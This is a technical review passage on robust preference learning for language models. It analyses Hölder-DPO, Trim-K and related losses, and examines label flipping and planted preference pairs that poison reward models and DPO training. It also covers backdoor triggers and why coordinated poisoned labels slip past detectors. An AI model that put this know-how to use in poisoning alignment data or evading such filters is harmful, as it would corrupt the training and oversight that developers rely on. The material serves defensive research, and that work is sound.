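### When flips are common or alike

RE-PO can handle frequent flips if they are random. When 90% of people prefer A to B, flipping a random 20% of the labels shrinks the score difference in an ordinary fit from 2.20 to 1.05. RE-PO recovers 2.20 if it correctly estimates label reliability as 0.8. R3M with $\lambda=0.5$ gives 1.55, and it would overshoot to 2.83 on the same data without flips.

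Estimating the reliability requires other comparisons, because C's two recorded wins in ten could mean either that the reliability is 0.8 and both wins are errors, or that it is 1 and both wins are genuine.

Flipped labels on similar pairs can make either method fail even when they are rare in the whole dataset. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs compare an answer that advertises a product with a plain one, people always prefer the plain one, and an attacker flips 60 of those labels. If the model treats the 100 pairs alike and no other labels affect its scores for them, R3M with $\lambda=0.5$ flags the 40 honest labels. RE-PO, with a single reliability above one half for all annotators, also gives the honest labels less confidence than the flipped ones. The sparsity assumption still holds, because only 0.06% of all labels are corrupt. The failure would also barely change the average squared error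 in R3M's theorem, since errors of 3 in all 100 score differences would add only 0.009 to it.

Tibshirani compared error terms with a label-flipping model similar to RE-PO. With 50 features and a random 30% of the negative labels flipped, ordinary logistic regression was 79.6% accurate, regression with error terms 81.1%, and the flipping model 87.1%. Another simulation used a single feature and flipped every negative label at one extreme of its range. Ordinary regression was then 87.1% accurate, the flipping model 91.2%, and regression with error terms 91.7%. The flipped examples were similar to one another, but a model with one feature cannot fit such a cluster without getting many other labels wrong.

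Text models are much more flexible. When Tibshirani trained classifiers with hundreds of thousands of features to recognize people's names, the flipping model's estimated error rates fell to zero, and it became ordinary logistic regression. Error terms still helped, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.0 points on a human annotator's labels but only 0.9 points on labels from a rule-based program. Tibshirani suggests that the program made the same mistake on many similar words, which makes it hard for any robust classifier to identify the wrong labels. A large reward model is even more flexible, and once it fits a group of flipped labels, R3M's error terms for them return to zero and RE-PO's confidence in them approaches one.

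*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) drops the requirement that errors become rarer as the dataset grows. It allows a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels to be corrupt and fits the logistic model to the $1-\varepsilon$ share that gives the highest likelihood. But if eight of the ten comparisons between A and C are flipped and $\varepsilon$ is 20%, the eight flipped labels are the most probable, so this method would discard the two uncorrupted ones.

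## A training loss that ignores extreme labels: Hölder-DPO

R3M caps the pull of a surprising label at $\lambda$. Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces that pull toward zero as the margin becomes more negative, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training. The loss is therefore redescending, like hard thresholding in regression. The method also estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that many, without trusted labels.

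### Which losses are redescending

Fujisawa and colleagues use the influence function to estimate how far a small share of flipped labels would shift a model trained on clean data. They assume the margin's gradient is bounded, so whether the shift disappears for extreme flips depends only on the pull as the margin tends to minus infinity. They apply this test to five existing losses.

- **DPO** has a pull of $1-\sigma(m)$, which tends to 1.
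- **IPO** penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so its pull grows without limit.
- **Conservative DPO** treats every label as if it had a chance $c$ of being wrong. Its pull tends to $1-c$.
- **Robust DPO** adjusts the loss so that, averaged over random flips at a known rate $c$, it equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Its pull tends to $(1-c)/(1-2c)$. For $c=0.2$ that is 1.33, more than under DPO.
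- **Dr. DPO** gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. The paper concludes that its pull does not vanish either.

The conclusion about Dr. DPO appears to be wrong. Write $s_i=\sigma(m_i)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $i$. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, define the loss as $-\beta'\log\big(\frac1N\sum_i s_i^{1/\beta'}\big)$, where $\beta'$ is a positive constant. Differentiating it gives label $i$ a pull of

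$$\frac{s_i^{1/\beta'}(1-s_i)}{\frac1N\sum_j s_j^{1/\beta'}}.$$

The average in the denominator covers the whole dataset, so the clean labels keep it well above zero, and an extreme flipped label's influence vanishes. The proof instead averages over the flipped labels alone, which makes their weights average 1 however extreme the flips become. With the correct average, Dr. DPO is redescending too.

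A redescending loss may not be robust to many flipped labels, because the influence function describes only the effect of a vanishingly small share of them. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) make this point about influence-based guarantees in general in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*. Experiments are needed to determine whether Hölder-DPO can cope with 40% of labels flipped.

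### The loss and its pull

Ordinary DPO minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between the recorded labels and the model's probabilities. Hölder-DPO replaces it with the density-power divergence, which gives less weight to outcomes that the model finds improbable. In practice, training minimizes the average over all labels of

$$\ell(m)=-(1+\gamma)\,s^\gamma+\gamma\,s^{1+\gamma},\qquad s=\sigma(m).$$

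The constant $\gamma$ is positive, and the experiments use 2 by default. The code in Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne's *HolderDPO* (2025) computes exactly this formula. Since the derivative of $s$ with respect to $m$ is $s(1-s)$, the pull of a label is

$$-\frac{d\ell}{dm}=\gamma(1+\gamma)\,s^\gamma(1-s)-\gamma(1+\gamma)\,s^{1+\gamma}(1-s)=\gamma(1+\gamma)\,s^\gamma(1-s)^2.$$

The factor $s^\gamma$ makes the pull vanish when the model considers a label very unlikely.

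The density-power divergence is not always redescending. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) notes that it isn't for the normal distribution, although the closely related γ-score is. The general proof for Hölder-DPO avoids this problem by assuming that two terms are each zero at the optimum, when only their sum has to be. The training loss doesn't need that assumption, because it is a plain average over labels and an extreme label's pull vanishes by itself.

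The table compares the pulls. UDPO is another redescending loss, set here for an assumed flip rate of 20%.

| Margin | DPO | R3M, λ = 0.2 | UDPO | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.012 | below 0.001 |
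| −5 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant rescales all its pulls, so the pattern within a column matters more than the absolute numbers. Under DPO, a label with a margin of −3 has almost twice the pull of a label on a tie. Under Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=2$, it has only 3% of the pull of a label on a tie. At $\gamma=6$, labels with a margin of about 1.1, which the model already agrees with, have the strongest pull.

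Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, 2026) derived UDPO by assuming that each label has the same chance $\eta$ of being flipped. UDPO's pull is the same as RE-PO's with the reliability fixed at $1-\eta$. They prove that setting $\eta$ too high does no harm, but they also assume that everyone truly prefers the same response. If 10% of people honestly prefer the other response and no labels are flipped, the correct margin is 2.20, but setting $\eta$ to 20% pushes the margin up without limit.

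### How a split vote comes out

Hölder-DPO treats honest dissent in much the same way. Suppose the model treats a group of comparisons between responses A and B alike, and a share $q$ of their labels favours A. If $s$ is the model's probability that A wins, the pulls in the two directions balance when

$$q\,s^\gamma(1-s)^2=(1-q)(1-s)^\gamma s^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (2-\gamma)\,m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

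With $\gamma=1$, this gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry answer, in which the flips shrink the margin. With $\gamma=2$, the left side is always zero, so no finite margin solves the equation when the vote is uneven. The margin instead grows in the majority's favor for as long as training continues.

In the earlier example, random flips shrink the fitted margin from its true value of 2.20 to 1.05 in an ordinary fit. With Hölder-DPO at $\gamma=2$, the fitted margin rises past both values and keeps growing. Every label that favours B then becomes extremely improbable under the model, including labels from people who honestly prefer B.

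This behaviour comes from an approximation. For a choice between two responses, the exact density-power divergence includes a sum over both possible labels, $s^{1+\gamma}+(1-s)^{1+\gamma}$. Fujisawa and colleagues replace this sum with an average over the recorded labels, and they list the coarseness of this approximation among the method's limitations. With the exact sum, the loss would still be redescending, but the fitted probability would match the recorded share for any $\gamma$.

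The shortcut does help against masking. In the ten comparisons that C truly loses to A, two flipped labels mask each other in an ordinary fit. With $\gamma=2$, up to four flipped labels are in the minority and stand out more clearly as training continues. If six or more labels are flipped, they become the majority, and the correct labels stand out instead.

### Estimating how many labels are wrong

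Detection takes four steps.

1. Train the language model with the Hölder-DPO loss.
2. Calculate the probability $s_i$ that the trained model gives to each recorded label.
3. Estimate the share of wrong labels, $\hat\epsilon$, from these probabilities.
4. Flag the $N\hat\epsilon$ labels with the lowest probabilities, where $N$ is the size of the dataset.

Like R3M, Hölder-DPO ranks labels in the same order as their losses, so any improvement on the usual screen must come from a less distorted fit and an automatic cutoff. It doesn't need gradients for individual labels, so it takes much less computation than influence functions.

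The idea behind step 3 comes from *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models* (2013). If the loss ignores the bad records, the model has to account only for the clean ones, which make up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the data. Multiplying the model's probabilities by an adjustable factor lets the fit reveal that share, and the best factor has a closed form. With the shortcut described above, however, the formula always gives a clean share of at least 100%. Fujisawa and colleagues correct this by multiplying it by the average probability:

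$$\hat\xi=\left(\frac1N\sum_i s_i\right)\frac{\sum_i s_i^\gamma}{\sum_i s_i^{1+\gamma}},\qquad \hat\epsilon=1-\hat\xi.$$

The Hölder-DPO paper proves that the corrected $\hat\xi$ never exceeds 1, so $\hat\epsilon$ is never negative. The printed formula, $\min\{0,1-\hat\xi\}$, would therefore give zero contamination for every dataset, so the minimum must be a misprint for the maximum.

The estimate is exact if the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. Less extreme probabilities make it too low, even when every clean label ranks above every flipped one. Suppose 40% of the labels are flipped and $\gamma=2$. If clean labels have a probability of 0.9 and flipped ones 0.1, the estimate is 35%. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it drops to 18%. If the model has memorized all the labels and gives each a probability of 0.99, the estimate is zero.

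### Tests with planted flips

In the IMDb test, a language model has to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Fujisawa and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of each review, generated four continuations with GPT2-large and formed all six possible pairs. They used scores from SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier, to label the better continuation in each pair. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 for training and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random.

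At every flip rate, the classifier scored Hölder-DPO higher on average than DPO and its variants. Hölder-DPO's estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. The next table covers the test with 40% of the labels flipped. The paper gives the estimated rate and the precision, and their product divided by 0.4 is the recall. The last column shows how many flips would remain after deleting the flagged labels.

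| γ | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Recall | Flips among the remaining labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

The default setting flags few correct labels but misses 45% of the flips. Setting $\gamma$ to 6 catches many more and gave the highest average score, 0.956 against 0.942. But the estimated flip rate ranges from 24% to 44% depending on $\gamma$, and a developer who didn't know the true rate couldn't tell which estimate was right. Fujisawa and colleagues consider extensive tuning unnecessary because $\gamma=2$ already beats the other losses. That is true for the quality of the trained model, but not for the number of flips found.

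Hölder-DPO detected flipped labels almost perfectly on Golden HH, which has 42,500 training pairs. It was tested with two small language models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and with up to 40% of the labels flipped. It also had the highest win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano, and was the only method to pass 50% with Phi-2.

However, Golden HH makes detection unusually easy. As *PLC-DPO* (2026) also describes, the dataset replaces the preferred responses in HH with better generated ones. These came from GPT-4, so a correct label favours GPT-4's answer over one from a much older model, and a flipped label does the opposite. A model can find the flips by learning to recognize GPT-4's style, without judging which answer is better.

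The third test used OASST1, a set of 18,000 messages in 35 languages, with 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows win rates for two larger models.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Dr. DPO came second with both models, which fits the calculation that the pull of extreme labels also vanishes under its loss. Robust DPO, which gives such labels the strongest pull of the four, came last. The paper reports win rates for this dataset but not how many flipped labels the method found.

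None of the three tests compares Hölder-DPO's detection with an ordinary loss screen. The paper says that the other losses do not support detection, but a model trained with any of them also gives each label a probability, which can be used to rank the labels. The plain screen that Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested had a precision and recall of about 78% when 40% of labels were flipped, but they used a different dataset, so the results don't show how much of Hölder-DPO's accuracy comes from the new loss. No independent replication appears to have been published.

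### A quarter of Anthropic's labels

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the original HH dataset without adding any flips. Using Phi-2, they estimated that about 25% of its labels were contaminated, the highest estimate among the three datasets they examined. They consider this consistent with earlier reports of substantial noise in HH.

Sincere disagreement alone could produce the same number. Suppose no label in a dataset is wrong, but in every pair a quarter of people prefer the less popular response. If the model learns these proportions exactly, it gives the majority's labels a probability of 0.75 and the rest 0.25. The formula with $\gamma=2$ then gives a contamination rate of 15%. But the loss keeps pushing the probabilities past the correct proportions, towards 1 for the majority's labels and 0 for the others, and the estimate rises to 25%.

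The estimate could also be too low. At the same setting, the method reported 24% in the IMDb test when the true rate was 40%. Like disagreement between annotators, the estimate cannot be read as an error rate.

The two flagged examples in the paper look like disagreements about whether to favor helpfulness or harmlessness. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or a tracker among someone else's belongings. Both answers help, but the one the annotator rejected gives more specific advice. Fujisawa and colleagues count the label as a flip because the rejected answer is more helpful. But an annotator trying to limit harm would have good reason to prefer the vaguer answer, and HH was meant to teach harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Fujisawa and colleagues describe a consistent pattern of such cases in the flagged data, where a model should refuse the request but neither response does.

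Deleting the flagged labels improved the win rate of every training method. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the reduced dataset beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full one. This is evidence that the flagged pairs made poor training data, but not that their labels were wrong. If both responses to a dangerous request are bad, removing the pair may help regardless of which one the label favours. The experiment also has no control that deletes the same number of pairs, chosen at random or by ordinary loss.

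Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, but inappropriate for deliberation, where minority views matter.

### Flips on close pairs

The theory behind the estimate assumes that a model with the true preferences would assign a very low probability to nearly every flipped label. This is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but when the two answers are close, the model would assign a flipped label about the same probability as a correct one.

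The 2026 paper by Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara gives a formula for the resulting error. If the true contamination rate is $\epsilon_0$ and the model is correct, the estimate tends to

$$\epsilon_0\left(1-\frac{\rho}{C}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the average of the model's probability raised to the power $\gamma$ over the bad records, and $C$ is the same average over clean ones. This version uses the exact sum over possible outcomes, so it does not count honest dissent as contamination. For a pair in which a share $p$ of people prefer A, with random flips and $\gamma=2$, $\rho$ is $p(1-p)$ and $C$ is $p^3+(1-p)^3$. The table shows what the formula would report for a true flip rate of 20%.

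| True share preferring A | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 11.4% |
| 60% | 2.9% |

On pairs with a 60–40 split, the method would overlook most of the flips. The IMDb test mostly avoided this problem by dropping pairs with similar scores, and Golden HH avoided it by pairing answers of very different quality. Annotators' mistakes are probably more common on close pairs, where brief inattention is enough to change the choice. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a different loss, FA-DPO, for flips whose probability depends on the pair.

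The 2026 paper also addresses uncertainty in the estimate with a method called Hölder–Bayes, which uses many plausible combinations of model and contamination rate instead of a single best fit. Different combinations can flag different numbers of records, and a record's final score is the share of combinations that flag it. A record near the cutoff therefore gets an intermediate score instead of being simply flagged or not.

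### When bad labels win locally

Because a redescending loss is nonconvex, the result can depend on where training starts and which labels the model learns from first. In DPO, the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and every label has the same influence. The most common pattern among similar pairs sets the initial direction of training. Labels that contradict this pattern get negative margins and lose their influence, which makes the initial direction harder to reverse.

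In the earlier example, an attacker flips 60 of 100 labels on advertising answers. The flipped labels outweigh the others from the start, so Hölder-DPO learns the wrong preference and, like R3M, flags the 40 unflipped labels. Ordinary DPO would also learn the wrong preference, but the unflipped labels would keep a strong influence against it during training. Under Hölder-DPO, that influence fades as the model becomes more confident.

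With $\gamma$ above 2, even a minority of flips can outweigh the honest labels. Suppose seven honest labels and three flips fall on similar pairs, with $\gamma=6$. If the margin starts at zero, the honest labels outweigh the flips. But if the model has already learned from other data to give the honest labels a margin of −0.3, their combined pull is 0.58, while the three flips have a combined pull of 0.82 and drive the margin further down. This happens whenever the margin starts below −0.21. The setting that found the most flips in the IMDb test, where flips were random, is therefore riskier when bad labels share a pattern.

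Fujisawa and colleagues tested only random flips, but *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides some evidence about patterned ones. It compared random flips with flips that depended on response length, training Pythia-2.8B on HH with DPO and Dr. DPO. The table shows how often the trained models ranked each pair of responses correctly.

| Flipped labels | Random: DPO | Random: Dr. DPO | By length: DPO | By length: Dr. DPO |
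|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Dr. DPO did better than DPO at every rate of random flips, and also when 10% of the labels were flipped by length. When 20% or more were flipped by length, it did worse than DPO and fell below the 50% expected from guessing. A redescending loss would produce this result if the model learned the length rule early and then ignored the correct labels that contradicted it. The experiment did not include Hölder-DPO, in which the influence of extreme labels falls to zero in a similar way.

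## Deliberate label flips and trimming before training

Honest mistakes are usually scattered, so they tend to stand out against the correct labels around them. An attacker can coordinate bad records so that they are consistent with one another, which can cause masking. An attacker can also make each record look ordinary, so that it may not stand out even to a model trained on clean data. In 2018, Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang showed that coordinated bad points could pass several common filters.

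There can also be very few bad records. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites an attack that flipped only 0.3% of preference labels and got past conventional defences.

### What detectors caught

Text-to-image models also learn from preference pairs, in which people choose the better of two pictures. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) planted pairs in such a dataset and measured how many six detectors caught. They added new pairs with honest labels instead of flipping existing labels. In a blind check of 120 planted pairs, people chose the image the attack needed them to choose in 92% of cases and marked fewer than 1% of the planted images as suspicious. Having people recheck every label would therefore have confirmed nearly all of the planted ones.

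In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The last two columns give the share of planted pairs caught when the cutoff wrongly flags 1% or 5% of the clean pairs.

| Detector | Score | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, preferred image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation forest, preferred image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
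| Mahalanobis distance, difference between images | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, difference between images | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Low margin | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The first four detectors look for unusual features. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. Its scores below 0.5 mean the planted pairs looked more typical than the clean ones.

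The last row shows the usual screen for surprising labels. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 4.5% of the planted pairs, no better than flagging pairs at random. It failed because the planted pairs were not surprising. Masking cannot explain the result, since Duan and colleagues trained the reward model on clean data and set every cutoff on clean pairs.

In most of the study's attacks, planted pairs made up 2% of the data, or 200 pairs in a dataset of 10,000. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the better of the two reward scores would catch 17 of the 200 and wrongly flag 490 clean pairs. Mahalanobis distance on the preferred image would catch 48, with the same number of false alarms. Even 48 may be too high an estimate, since the planted images came from one image generator and the clean ones from 18, and the detector may have partly been responding to that difference.

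Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already judged detection ineffective for text in *Best-of-Venom*. They added pairs, equal to 1–5% of the original data, that favoured a positive or negative mention of a chosen company, group or organization. They based their judgment on how closely the planted replies resembled the originals in wording and meaning, which is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate.

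Testing the finished reward model on ordinary pairs did not reveal the attack either. On HH, its accuracy was 71.8% with or without the planted data. The clean and poisoned models differed only when the researchers compared planted replies with the originally preferred ones. A clean model scored the planted reply higher in 22% of these comparisons, and the poisoned models did in 88%. On Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes, the figures were 65% and 90%, so the clean model was a less useful baseline there. To run this test, a developer would also have to know which replies to compare.

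Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest training the language model and the reward model on data from different sources, a defence that does not require finding the planted pairs. When they used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned language model's answers, it seldom picked one with the planted content unless most of the answers contained it.

### Detecting altered inputs

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports much better detection, but of a different target, inputs that have been altered to reverse a reward model's preference. One kind of alteration activates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learned from poisoned training data and shows when a particular trigger appears.

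The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates another network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers trained a classifier on these features, using normal and altered inputs, and tested it on a reward model that had learned a backdoor from training data with 10% poisoned examples. On HH, the classifier correctly identified whether an input contained the trigger 92.7% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a classifier trained on the raw internal activity.

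The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of alteration, using known examples of that kind. Someone searching for an unknown attack would have no such examples. The method also examines inputs to a reward model that has already been trained, so it can detect a trigger in an input but cannot identify the training pairs that created the backdoor.

The classifier could not find label flips even if someone ran it on the training data, because it receives only the absolute differences between the two responses' features for each pair. These stay the same when the responses are swapped.

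### Spectral filters

A spectral filter looks for the extra variation that a group of bad examples adds to a dataset. It takes four steps.

1. Represent each example by a list of numbers from a network.
2. Subtract the average over all examples.
3. Find the direction in which the examples vary most, called the top singular vector.
4. Measure how far each example lies along that direction, and flag the farthest.

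Bad examples can make one another easier to detect here, the opposite of masking. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data forms a group whose average lies a distance $D$ from that of the rest, the group adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. But ordinary differences, such as the topics of the prompts, also create variance. Suppose that without the group, some other direction has 1 unit more variance than this line. With a group that makes up 20% of the data, the line has more variance than the other direction only if $D$ is greater than 2.5. With a group of 2%, $D$ must be greater than 7.1.

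Tests on other kinds of data are discouraging. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tried spectral filtering on poisoned examples without an obvious trigger. With 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34, barely better than the 0.33 that flagging every example would score. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes a spectral filter as effective because it flagged 873 of 50,285 social media examples, but that count is not evidence of accuracy because the researchers had decided in advance to flag about the top 2%.

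A preference pair is naturally represented by its feature difference, $v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$, and flipping the label reverses the sign of $v$. Without step 2, the original and flipped versions lie equally far from the origin along any direction, so the filter cannot separate them. With step 2, random flips form a separate group only if preferred responses differ from rejected ones in a consistent direction. If the average difference for correct labels is $\mu$, the flipped labels centre on $-\mu$, which is $2\lVert\mu\rVert$ away.

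Nobody appears to have published a test of spectral filters on preference data. Duan and colleagues left these filters out of their comparison because the filters assume that bad examples are mislabelled, and the pairs planted in the study were not mislabelled.

### Removing the pairs that a flip would affect most

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed Trim-K, a defence for DPO that deletes the $K$ pairs on which a flip could do the most damage, without trying to find the flipped labels. $K$ is the largest number of flips that the developer wants to guard against.

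The analysis covers log-linear policies, in which a fixed network turns each response into features $\psi(x,y)$ and training adjusts only the weights on those features. For a pair with margin $m_i$ and feature difference $v_i$, the gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta(1-\sigma(m_i))\,v_i$. A flip reverses the signs of both $m_i$ and $v_i$, so the gradient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(m_i)\,v_i$. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

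$$\beta\,\sigma(m_i)\,v_i+\beta\,(1-\sigma(m_i))\,v_i=\beta\,v_i.$$

The change does not depend on the margin, so it is the same at every stage of training. Its size, $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the pair's score. Trim-K calculates all the scores once, deletes the $K$ highest-scoring pairs and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

Masking cannot occur, because the score depends on neither the labels nor a model fitted to them. The ten comparisons between responses A and C all have the same score, however many of their labels are flipped, so Trim-K treats them alike, apart from ties at the cutoff. If it deletes all ten, C's score depends on the rest of the dataset.

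The drawback of Trim-K is that it deletes correct labels as readily as flipped ones. Like leverage, its score measures how much a pair could affect the trained model, and pairs with very different responses are often the most informative. On the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, a similar rule would discard the good leverage points that least trimmed squares keeps.

A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives the $K$ highest-scoring ones less weight. Among these, the pair ranked $r$ gets a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant. The other pairs keep a weight of 1. With the main experiment's settings, the weight rises from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 for the $K$th.

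### What the bound guarantees

Let $S_K$ be the sum of the $K$ largest scores among $N$ pairs. Without any defence, $K$ flips can move the average gradient by at most $S_K/N$. They reach this bound only if they hit the $K$ highest-scoring pairs and those pairs' feature differences all point the same way.

After Trim-K, the largest remaining score is $\delta$. At most $K$ of the $N-K$ remaining pairs can have flipped labels, so these flips move the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$.

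But deleting pairs also changes the average gradient, even if every label is correct. Write $\bar g_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{removed}}$ for the average gradients of the two groups with their correct labels. Since the full average is a weighted mix of the two, deletion changes it by

$$\frac KN\left(\bar g_{\text{kept}}-\bar g_{\text{removed}}\right).$$

A pair's gradient is never longer than its score, so this change is at most $(K\delta+S_K)/N$. Adding the effect of the surviving flips gives the closed-form bound:

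$$\frac{S_K}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The closed-form bound for Trim-K is never smaller than the bound without a defence, because its first term alone equals that bound. Trimming can reduce the worst case only if the model would have learned much the same from the removed pairs as from the rest.

For example, suppose that 10 of 100 pairs have a score of 1.5, the others have a score of 0.5, and $K=10$. The bound is 0.15 without a defence and 0.256 with Trim-K. If the two groups have the same average gradient, deletion does no harm and the Trim-K bound falls to 0.056. The Trim-K bound stays below 0.15 if the average gradients differ by less than 0.94.

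Yang and colleagues' theorem is useful because it covers every choice of up to $K$ flips, including one by an attacker who knows the defence. They say that it does not rank methods or predict which will do best against a particular attack.

They also limit how far the trained weights can drift. Suppose the gradient is off by at most $\Delta$, the step size is $\eta$, and the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction that training uses. Each step multiplies the existing gap between the attacked and clean weights by at most $1-\eta\mu$, then adds at most $\eta\Delta$. The gap therefore never exceeds $\Delta/\mu$, however long training lasts.

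This limit is loose when $\mu$ is small, which happens when margins are large. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$ on distance from the reference weights raises the curvature to $\mu+\lambda$. But it also pulls the model away from the ordinary DPO solution and adds up to $\lambda R$ to the gradient error, where $R$ is the largest distance from the reference weights that the analysis allows.

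### Certificates and attackers who adapt

A certificate of robustness is a proven limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) that earlier certificates assume an attacker who corrupts a dataset once, before training. Companies that keep updating a model with users' feedback face a harder case, because an attacker can watch how the model changes and adjust the attack in response.

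A running average shows how a certificate can cover such an attacker. Each new value $z$ updates the estimate $\theta$ to $(1-\eta)\theta+\eta z$. With probability $\varepsilon$, an attacker chooses $z$ from a permitted range, and otherwise $z$ comes from honest data with mean $\mu_0$. In the long run, the estimate averages $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_0$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the attacker's average value, so this average differs from $\mu_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest permitted distance from $\mu_0$. If the attacker chooses 2% of the values and must stay within 10 units of $\mu_0$, the difference is at most 0.2.

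Bose and colleagues derive more general certificates by treating the attacker's choices as a sequential decision problem and bounding the best result the attacker could achieve. They calculate these certificates for mean estimation and linear classifiers, and leave other learning algorithms to future work. Neither their result nor the one for Trim-K covers a language model whose weights are all trained.

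### Tests with 48,000 flipped labels

Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 SHP pairs after flipping 48,000 (30%) of the labels. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. They gave the defence the correct value of $K$ and chose the flips in three ways.

- Random flips could fall on any pair.
- The "top-impact" attack flipped the pairs with the highest scores.
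- The targeted attack chose flips that together steered the model towards a particular, different policy.

For 5,000 new prompts, the researchers compared each model's probabilities for 100 candidate responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the clean labels. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models match. It measures how much the attack and the defence have changed the model's probabilities, not how good its answers are.

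| Method | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
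| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best against the top-impact attack, where it reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the most favourable test possible, because the attack flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing those pairs, and Trim-K produced the same divergence when it deleted them from clean data.

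Plain Trim-K made matters worse against the targeted attack, raising the divergence from 0.289 to 0.335. It deleted 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs, along with 27,768 correct ones, which lowered the share of flipped labels in the training data from 30% to 25%. Losing the correct pairs apparently increased the divergence more than removing the flipped ones reduced it.

The penalty produced most of the improvement against the targeted attack, reducing the divergence to 0.130 without trimming. Trim-K lowered it further, to 0.118. Deleting the same number of pairs at random instead of by score gave a divergence about 0.009 higher. With random flips or clean data, however, random deletion did slightly better than deletion by score.

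Robust DPO did best by far against random flips, which it was designed to handle, and the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Under the targeted attack, Robust DPO and Dr. DPO both ended up more than three times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. Dr. DPO probably failed for the same reason it failed on flips based on response length.

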